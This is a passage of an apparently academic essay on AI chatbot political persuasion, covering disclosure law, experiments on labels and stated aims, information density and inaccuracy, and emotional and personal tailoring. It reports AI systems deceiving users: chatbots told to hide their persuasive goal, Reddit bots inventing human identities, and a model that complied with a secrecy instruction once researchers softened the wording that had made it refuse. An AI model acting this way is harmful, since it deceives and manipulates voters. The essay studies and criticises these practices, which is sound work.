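Like the council's ban on the leaflet, a hidden aim also distorts what people infer from silence. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious objection to the measure exists. If one does, a neutral chatbot would mention it nine times in ten, and a campaign's chatbot one time in ten. The voter asks, and the chatbot mentions no objection. If the chatbot is neutral, the voter should now put the chance of a serious objection at about 9%. If it belongs to the campaign, the chance is still about 47%, because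 that chatbot would probably have left the objection out anyway. A voter who mistakes the campaign's chatbot for a neutral one will therefore be far too confident that no serious objection exists, even if everything the chatbot said was true and the voter reasoned correctly from it.

An explanation of how officials transfer votes is equally good whoever gives it, because anyone can follow it with a pencil and a few pretend ballots. But few people check a turnout figure, and nobody can spot an omission without looking elsewhere, so on those points they have to rely on the source.

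One possible means-based limit, then, is that an AI system should not pursue a persuasive aim that it conceals. A system can comply by dropping the aim or disclosing it. The limit doesn't cover an unintended political slant that a chatbot picked up in training, since there is no aim to disclose. Disclosing an aim also doesn't excuse every way of pursuing it, since an open appeal to shame complies with the limit and can still be manipulative.

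### The machine, the aim and the sponsor

A speaker can hide that it is a machine, that it is trying to persuade, or who is paying for the message. People often know some of these things but not others. A voter who opens a chatbot app knows it's a machine but may not know that someone has instructed it to win votes. Someone who gets a text from a candidate's campaign knows who is paying and can guess why, but may think a volunteer typed it.

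European law also treats disclosing that a chatbot is an AI separately from disclosing who is behind a political message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, contrast two sets of EU rules. Article 50 of the AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, requires political advertisements to carry a label and the sponsor's name. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic of the targeting. But that regulation doesn't govern chatbots. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but an accurate Article 50 notice can still leave a voter unaware that the chatbot is campaigning.

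Knowing that a machine produced an argument seems to do little to weaken its effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

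In conversation, an AI label might even help the persuader. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Questions like the exercise one are far from politics, and other researchers have found that people are about equally persuadable whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI. Still, neither finding suggests that an AI label makes people more careful.

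### Stating the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated the policy again. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

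The control group saw no disclosure. The second group saw the EU's "AI generated" badge on a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same badge, but their card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when the card also gave the aim and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out any effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

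The label failed even though nearly 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, probably because it gave them no new information. In all three groups, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of the control group falsely remembered seeing a label.

It's more surprising that stating the aim made such a difference, because participants in every group heard that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy" and could have guessed that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Perhaps people don't make that inference until someone spells it out, or perhaps they disliked learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants read about the aim, the method and the secrecy on the same card. If they were reacting mainly to the secrecy, an honest campaign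 would lose less by announcing its aim.

The size of the shifts may not be typical of politics, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found chatbots especially persuasive. The disclosure reduced persuasion both on those of these policies where people were easier to persuade and on those where they were harder to persuade, though it might work less well once people have seen it many times.

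### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The chatbot had the same instructions in every group and no information about what each participant had seen. Participants who knew its aim could change the course of the conversation by replying differently, but the chatbot could draw on the same facts in every group. If its arguments were good, one might ask why knowing its aim should make them less convincing.

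Some discounting is reasonable, because the chatbot had instructions to lead with the most compelling evidence for one side, and a participant who knew this had good reason to suspect that other evidence existed. Participants who saw the aim also showed some signs of thinking harder. They reported looking for flaws and counterarguments more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

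But they also felt colder towards the chatbot and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that their support rose less on all 60 policies. Plain suspicion could produce the same pattern. The experiment can't tell the two apart because it compared only people's overall attitudes, not whether they discounted the chatbot's weak claims more than its strong ones.

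People who argue back more do not necessarily judge better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. These participants pushed back more and were less receptive, and the conversation corrected their misconceptions 28% less.

People can also fail to discount advice enough when they know who stands to gain from it, even when there is a right answer to find. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It had just as much influence when participants heard that a bank with an interest in their choice had provided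 it.

Disclosure improves descriptive autonomy only if people use the information to judge better, which the experiments leave uncertain. Under ascriptive autonomy, people have a claim to the information either way, because how much to trust a campaign is their decision. Voters have this claim even if they close the window on learning that a campaign runs the chatbot, and so miss a good argument.

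Developers therefore shouldn't judge a disclosure by how much it reduces persuasion. By that measure, they could improve an honest notice by adding a false claim that the chatbot lies. Such a notice would also manipulate readers, by giving them a false reason to distrust the chatbot.

### General warnings and live ones

A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without disclosing anything about that particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to a chatbot instructed to change their views, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in views by about 48%. In the second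 experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

Since AI labels failed, this result suggests that people respond to information about what a chatbot's purpose might be. But a general warning can't help a voter tell a campaign's chatbot from a neutral one. If the warning appears on both and the voter trusts both less, the voter will give too little weight to the fact that the neutral chatbot raised no objections. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was used to persuade, so the results don't settle how the warning would affect people's responses to an honest one. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI as a whole, which is somewhat reassuring. Orchinik and Rand want further work on making people more discerning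 instead of more sceptical of everything.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation, highlights the relevant words and explains what hidden incentive they might serve. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Participants with the interface moved 78% less towards that objective than those without it.

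Flagging particular words has an advantage over a general warning because the listener can check the sentence and judge whether the complaint is fair. The amount of detail also matters. In 12 preliminary interviews, Smith and colleagues found that people liked short tags under the chatbot's messages but rarely used a side panel listing every tactic used so far, which they found overwhelming. A campaign could also technically disclose its aim deep in its terms of service without helping the voter.

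### Eight weeks of covert argument

If hidden persuasion worked far better than open persuasion, concealment would be dangerous as well as disrespectful. The best field evidence so far is somewhat reassuring about the danger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

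Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people into persuasive conversations they might never have chosen, probably overstate the risk to democracies.

This doesn't show that hiding an aim weakens an argument, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open one could argue about it for a whole conversation. Isolating the effect of secrecy requires holding the conversation constant and varying only what people know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this and found that secrecy helped the persuader considerably.

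Shiffrin worries about steady influences that distort thinking over the long term, but for one policy over eight weeks, the influence barely accumulated. The complaint about concealment still holds even though the attempt mostly failed, because it concerns process harm. People who had used a chatbot for ordinary tasks for two months could reasonably object if they learned that it had been trying to change their political views, even without success.

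### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change them. They used AI accounts to post more than 1,500 comments without telling anyone, so users could not allow for a machine's involvement. For each post, the researchers generated sixteen possible replies, had a language model rank them, and published the top-ranked one after a random delay. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

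The aim to persuade was fairly open, since persuasion is what the forum is for, but users didn't know that they were arguing with machines or that researchers were behind them. Both facts mattered because of what the comments contained. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, using a language model to classify their tactics. About 43% claimed some identity in the first person, such as a profession or a background. Nearly 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside authorities such as research or laws. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority at all.

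An AI label would have made more difference here than in the UK experiment. Someone who says they counsel trauma victims is offering testimony, and readers lose their reason to believe it once they learn that a machine wrote it. The explanation of vote-splitting is equally sound when a machine gives it. The need for a label therefore depends on whether people already know they are talking to a machine and whether the speaker relies on claims of human experience.

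Disclosure wouldn't make it acceptable for a chatbot to invent a career. A chatbot that discloses its aim and sponsor and then claims to have spent years as a poll worker has still lied to the voter. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules aren't enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI persuasion routinely this year. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train chatbots to text voters in a candidate's style. A person usually writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Vector Political, one of these companies, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts this year and held more than 20,000 conversations, some lasting hours. Another company, Convos, worked with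 10 campaigns last year and was about halfway to its goal of 100 this year.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters so that more people would feel heard. These systems record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. So a voter who knows a chatbot is texting them might still think the campaign only wants their opinion. Campaigns can also use the answers to shape later messages, which a voter would want to know.

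The case for an AI label is unusually strong in texting, because a voter has little reason to suspect a machine when a person began the exchange. According to NPR, campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure too. Josh Justice, who runs a rival texting company, thinks campaigns should say immediately that voters are talking to persuasive bots. That would disclose the bot's purpose as well as its identity as a machine, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that disclosing the purpose would make more difference.

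Voters also object separately to the use of a chatbot and to the aim of persuading them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine contact from a campaign they disagreed with. They varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade. An aim to persuade increased the perceived threat to people's freedom by about 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for using a chatbot. The two had similar effects on how acceptable people found the contact. Using a chatbot did not significantly change people's willingness to take part in either country, so labelling it as one needn't drive voters away, and its main effect would be to lower their opinion of the campaign.

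That gives campaigns a reason to keep quiet. Vendors told NPR that their clients are reluctant to discuss using AI texting publicly, partly because they don't know how voters will react. Voluntary disclosure would penalise only the candid campaigns. A notice of purpose also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

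Developers don't need to wait for a law to train their models to refuse instructions to hide a persuasive aim. GPT-5.6 Terra evidently had no firm rule against following such instructions. In trial runs for the UK experiment, it refused about half the time to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", saying it couldn't campaign for a particular tax policy. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr softened the wording but kept the instruction to keep its goal secret, it argued for the flat tax in all ten runs.

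## Persuading by volume of claims and by inaccurate claims

Suppose a campaign's chatbot discloses who runs it and that it is meant to win votes for the ranked-choice measure, then argues for the measure using only factual claims and figures. This looks like rational persuasion, and experiments suggest that it is also how chatbots persuade best. That is a problem for a theory that limits only the means of persuasion, because a rule against guilt-tripping is easy to defend, but few people would want a rule against giving voters information. Yet a chatbot can make more claims in a few minutes than a voter could check in an hour, and some of them are false.

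### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments used 19 language models and 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

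Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of changes in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds.

The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion themselves. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment achieved little. They had more success training a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, then sending the highest-scoring of at least twelve candidates. This made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small one from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

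Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions about how to argue. Telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing were both less persuasive than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

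The successful methods shared a high information density, meaning many fact-checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experimental conditions. These figures come from comparing averages, so they don't show that one more claim would move a particular voter by 0.3 points.

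### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the newer GPT-4o, which was the most persuasive model, got only 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points. In those conversations, the chatbots made 22 claims on average, compared with fewer than six across all conditions. Nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

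The falsehoods seem more likely to have been a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict persuasion. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that has to keep supplying evidence eventually runs out of good facts and turns to worse ones.

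The researchers also told one model to make information up, and this did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if falsehoods did persuade better, the difference would have been hard to detect.

If inaccuracy is a by-product of training a chatbot to persuade, a developer can mislead voters without intending to. The chatbot may make more false claims even if it was never rewarded for lying. Strauss's objection to liars would not cover this, though the voters are still misinformed.

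### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin, Rand and others tested chatbots on people who were about to vote. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots persuaded people who opposed their candidate more than they persuaded existing supporters.

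Few of the Americans moved far enough to change how they planned to vote. The effects were larger in other experiments. Science News reports that in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, a chatbot supporting the candidate participants liked less moved them by roughly 10 points. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, in an experiment about a ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people probably have weaker opinions about a ballot measure or ranked-choice voting than about Donald Trump.

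Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. The chatbots made less use of emotional appeals and direct calls to vote, which were also less persuasive. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so these effects didn't depend on hiding that aim.

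The researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but some were not, so such an instruction is evidently not enough to prevent inaccurate claims. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than chatbots supporting left-leaning ones. A limit on inaccurate claims would therefore have restricted the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates more, which is a reason to have people of differing politics check the fact-checking.

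### Champion debaters

Speed and length accounted for most of the AI's advantage over skilled people. In their later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Its replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

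Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to human reply length and speed, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

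The AI became slower as well as briefer, which gave listeners more time to think of objections, so the result doesn't show that the number of claims accounted for the whole difference. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who averaged perhaps four or five, but only tied with them.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

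Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, regardless of their content. The data can't separate these explanations, but whether the persuasion respects listener autonomy depends on which is right. A voter who finds the one consideration that matters to them has responded to a reason, whereas one who is impressed by the length of the list has used a mental shortcut. A chatbot that exploits this shortcut manipulates the voter by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if every claim is true.

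### How long checking would take

Suppose the voter talks to the campaign's chatbot about ranked-choice voting for ten minutes. In the debater experiments, an unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the chatbot makes claims at the same steady rate, it will make about 26 (37 × 10 ÷ 14).

Suppose all 26 claims are separate and each takes three minutes to check. That includes finding a source, reading the relevant passage and comparing it with what the chatbot said. Checking them all would take 78 minutes, nearly eight times as long as the chat. The three minutes are a guess. The total would be 26 minutes at one minute each, and more than four hours at ten minutes each, which is realistic for a claim about turnout on which researchers disagree.

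A listener can feasibly check the claims of a less information-heavy chatbot. Across all the conditions in the 2025 experiments, chatbots averaged 5.6 claims in about nine minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute chat contains roughly six claims, which would take under 20 minutes to check.

The voter doesn't have to check everything, though. Suppose that five of the 26 claims are false, close to the overall rate in the 2025 experiments. A voter who spends nine minutes checking three claims at random has about a 49% chance of finding at least one falsehood. Checking five claims in 15 minutes raises the chance to 69%. Finding a falsehood would give the voter a reason not to rely on the chatbot, but wouldn't show which of the remaining claims were false. The voter may do better to check the two or three claims on which their decision depends.

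The debater experiments also made checking claims harder than it would be at home. A conversation ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes, which left time for about one check before each reply. A real voter can leave the conversation open overnight and check as many claims as they like. Most people presumably won't, but a long answer doesn't prevent them from doing so.

### The case for more information

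Making many claims to persuade someone is not objectionable in itself. A 300-page book on voting systems can make thousands of claims without manipulating its readers. A chatbot that can explain ranked-choice voting in depth to someone whose local paper ran one article on it serves the interest in information that Mill and Raz stressed.

Information also helps people abandon false beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and attributes the effect to the facts and evidence the chatbots supplied. The effect was not detectably weaker when the chatbot was presented as an expert, implicitly a human one. A developer that made its chatbot less informative to avoid persuading people would lose this benefit. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*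 argues that a model rewarded during training for leaving users' views unchanged might keep them from changing their minds even when they want to.

The comparison between a chatbot and a book is limited because thousands of people read the same edition of a book, so reviewers and rivals can find its errors on everyone's behalf. A chatbot writes its answer for one voter, and usually nobody else sees it. A book's reader can also look up the author and publisher before trusting a figure.

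Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that chatbots can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to doubt them. The success of chatbots against conspiracy theories therefore doesn't show that persuasion with facts favours the truth.

### When assessment becomes deference

A voter who can't assess 26 claims may take the chatbot's word for them. Deference isn't always a failure of autonomy, and Scanlon allowed for reliance on experts. But someone who consults an expert knows they are relying on another person's judgement. The voter may feel they weighed the evidence themselves, when they accepted most of it because there was so much of it and it sounded informed.

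Maynard (2026) proposes in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that the traits that make chatbots useful may bypass the ways people vet information, even when the information is accurate and nobody intends to deceive. This is a hypothesis, but the debater experiments make it more plausible, since listeners gave false claims about as much credit as true ones. Psychologists expect opinions formed with little scrutiny to fade quickly. The AI's effect did shrink from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the share that remained was at least as large as for the human persuaders, which fits the hypothesis less well.

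Deller (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that it is easier to train AI for persuasion than for truth, because developers can tell when a system has persuaded someone but often can't tell whether what it said was true. Deller expects systems to become extremely good at arguing for any conclusion, and many of their convincing arguments to have false conclusions or give no good reason for true ones. Finding an argument convincing would then no longer be good evidence that it is sound. Learning this would give people what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

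*Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna, 2026) recounts Deller's comparison of arguments to diamonds. People could once identify a diamond by how well it conducted heat. In the 1990s manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a substitute that passes the same test, so passing became weak evidence that a stone was a diamond. Distrusting all arguments would not solve the problem, since people would then reject the good ones too.

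McKenna accepts the danger but thinks Deller is wrong about its source. The heat test for diamonds failed because moissanite was so common, regardless of how easily each stone passed. Similarly, AI arguments can be dangerous even if they are only as convincing as good human ones, provided there are enough of them. Suppose 90 of the 100 arguments that would convince a voter are sound. If AI adds 400 equally convincing arguments, half of them sound, the sound share falls to 290 out of 500, or 58%, although no argument has become more persuasive.

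This version has the advantage of not depending on forecasts about future systems. It also explains why clever people haven't already ruined argument. Intellectuals write plenty of persuasive cases for incompatible conclusions, many of which must be wrong, but they write slowly. The results with debaters offer some support, since the AI lost its lead when it had to argue at a human pace. But those experiments tested single conversations, and McKenna is concerned with the arguments circulating in a whole society.

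Both versions of the argument are most worrying if people have few ways to judge a claim besides how convincing it seems. In politics, people can also consider who is making the claim, how often that source has been right, and whether the evidence is where the source says it is. Persuasive systems aren't inevitably unreliable, either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

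### Limits on claims

Four limits on what a chatbot claims and how many claims it makes could help voters judge those claims. Theories of listener autonomy support some of these limits more than others.

The easiest limit to defend is that a chatbot should not assert what it knows to be false. Strauss's comparison of lying with coercion directly supports this limit, as does Godfrey-Smith's concern about damage to trust. It is less obvious what a chatbot knows, but a workable test is to ask it separately, in neutral terms, whether the claim is true. If it answers that ranked-choice voting has no proven effect on turnout, it shouldn't tell a voter that ranked-choice voting raised turnout by a fifth. This limit would forbid a chatbot from making up evidence when a campaign instructs it to. But it would miss many of the errors a chatbot makes when it runs short of good facts, because the chatbot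 may have no settled answer for its claims to contradict.

Requiring calibration would cover more of those errors. A speaker is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so about nine in ten of the claims they call 90% certain are true. The AI systems in the debater experiments hedged less than the human persuaders, although they also used fewer words of emphasis. If the evidence on turnout is thin, a calibrated chatbot would say so. Theories based on the listener's interest in information support this limit best, because under them even an honest mistake is a loss to the voter. Scanlon's account of relying on experts supports it too, since a voter can't decide how far to trust a claim if the chatbot presents guesses and established facts in the same tone.

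Sources would make checking faster. If a link to the exact passage cut the time per claim from three minutes to one, the voter could check all 26 claims in less than half an hour. Links would improve descriptive autonomy even for a voter who opened only a few, and they would help reporters and rival campaigns find mistakes. But a citation can itself become a shortcut, because people may trust a claim more when it has a link and never open the link. The source therefore has to exist and support the claim. A chatbot that cited a real report for a figure the report doesn't contain would mislead the voter more effectively than one that cited nothing.

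The hardest limit to justify is that an answer's length should fit the question. Shiffrin's interest in thinking free of distortion supports this limit if volume alone makes people stop assessing what they read, but the experiments don't establish that it does. The interest in information counts against the limit. Ascriptive autonomy does too, because someone who wants all 26 claims is entitled to ask for them. These considerations favour a default length that the voter can change. If a voter asks what the measure would do, the chatbot could explain the count, give the main arguments on each side and offer to say more.

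A developer's reason for shortening answers also matters. Holding the AI to human length and speed made it about 4 points less persuasive, so a company that wanted to reduce its chatbot's influence might cap every reply. That would restrict the chatbot for being persuasive, regardless of how it persuades. Shortening an answer so that the voter can follow and check it is different, as long as the chatbot still includes the other side and supplies the rest when the voter asks.

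## Emotional pressure, personal tailoring and flattery

A chatbot whose claims are few, accurate and well sourced can still rely less on addressing the question than on frightening the voter, exploiting something it knows about them, or agreeing with whatever they already think. Good advisers do things that look similar, so a developer has to define each behaviour narrowly enough to avoid restricting good advice.

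### Feelings that fit the facts

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, reject some computer scientists' view that every appeal to emotion is a fallacy, because someone whose house is burning has good reason to be afraid. An emotion fits the facts if the situation has the feature the emotion responds to, and to about the degree the emotion suggests. Emotional pressure means getting someone to believe or do something by stirring up a feeling that doesn't fit the facts, or by stirring one up without caring whether it fits.

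A voter who promised to drive a neighbour to the polls and forgot has something to feel guilty about, but a voter who merely doubts ranked-choice voting doesn't. Similarly, the fact that most neighbours support ranked-choice voting may be weak evidence for it if they have studied it, but a warning that they will look down on anyone who votes no isn't evidence for it.

False urgency deceives people and also takes away time they would have used to think. A chatbot should tell a voter that registration closes tonight if it does, but it should not invent the deadline.

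A chatbot that tells voters how likely a risk is can largely leave them to judge how frightening it is. If officials reject one ballot in 500 over marking errors, the chatbot can give that figure along with the story of a pensioner whose ballot they rejected.

Chen and colleagues had language models add emotional wording to fallacious arguments while keeping the logic the same. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more people are keeping them, and a model added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play. Readers were 5.5% less accurate at recognising that the emotional versions were fallacious, and their scores for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. Yet they found these versions only slightly more convincing. A developer that measured only how far people's views moved could therefore miss much of the harm to their reasoning.

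In experiments on political attitudes, information has generally persuaded people more than emotional appeals, but this may not hold for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, chatbots instructed to give information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points over a control conversation, the smallest gain among eight strategies. The other strategies included stirring up emotion and getting people to imagine regretting not acting. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

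The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already favoured the petition, so a campaign could be tempted to use guilt and regret on its own supporters. It would probably lose little by avoiding these appeals, because the most effective single strategy, at 21.2 points, was helping people plan when and how they would act. A chatbot can ask a supporter what time they will go to the polls without pressuring their judgement.

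### Answering a concern or exploiting a weakness

Suppose the voter mentions having poor eyesight. A chatbot that explains how to enlarge the ranked ballot is responding to the voter's concern. If the chatbot instead infers from the remark that the voter dreads making mistakes, and dwells on spoiled ballots to win a "no" vote, it is exploiting a weakness.

Responsive tailoring uses what people have revealed to find considerations that matter to them, while exploitative tailoring uses it to find whatever will bypass their judgement. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the chatbot could explain its choice to the voter without undermining the effect. It could safely say "I mentioned enlarged ballots because you said your eyesight is poor", but saying "I mentioned spoiled ballots because you seem to panic easily" would ruin the attempt.

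Much political tailoring is less clear-cut. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write speeches for climate action that appealed to different moral values. One stressed fairness to the poor, and another loyalty to community and country. Both gave reasons a listener could weigh, and speakers have always chosen their reasons with the audience in mind. But someone who hears only the version a politician has tailored to them can't compare it with the versions other people hear.

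Early studies suggested that tailoring was powerful. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues found that people often preferred messages that matched their personality or politics. Telling participants that an AI had written iPhone advertisements for particular personalities did not detectably weaken this preference. However, political matching had only modest effects on how much money people would give. In one sub-study, each one-standard-deviation increase in liberalism was associated with giving about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to a politician whose speeches matched liberal values. In another, where each person saw only one speech, matching had no significant effect on donations.

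In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Debating GPT-4 when it had this information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a person who did not have it.

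The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* gave the advantage as 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information out-argued people, but not that the information was the reason.

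In much larger experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain from tailoring of 0.43 percentage points. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of them, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Most of these systems used facts that people had knowingly supplied. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, instead gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Before participants knew the chatbot could receive these signals, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Only 24 people took part, and the chatbot was also told to infer their emotional state and adapt its tone, which may explain some of the difference. The result is suggestive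 at best, but it concerns the kind of tailoring listeners have most reason to resent, because people can't control how their pupils respond.

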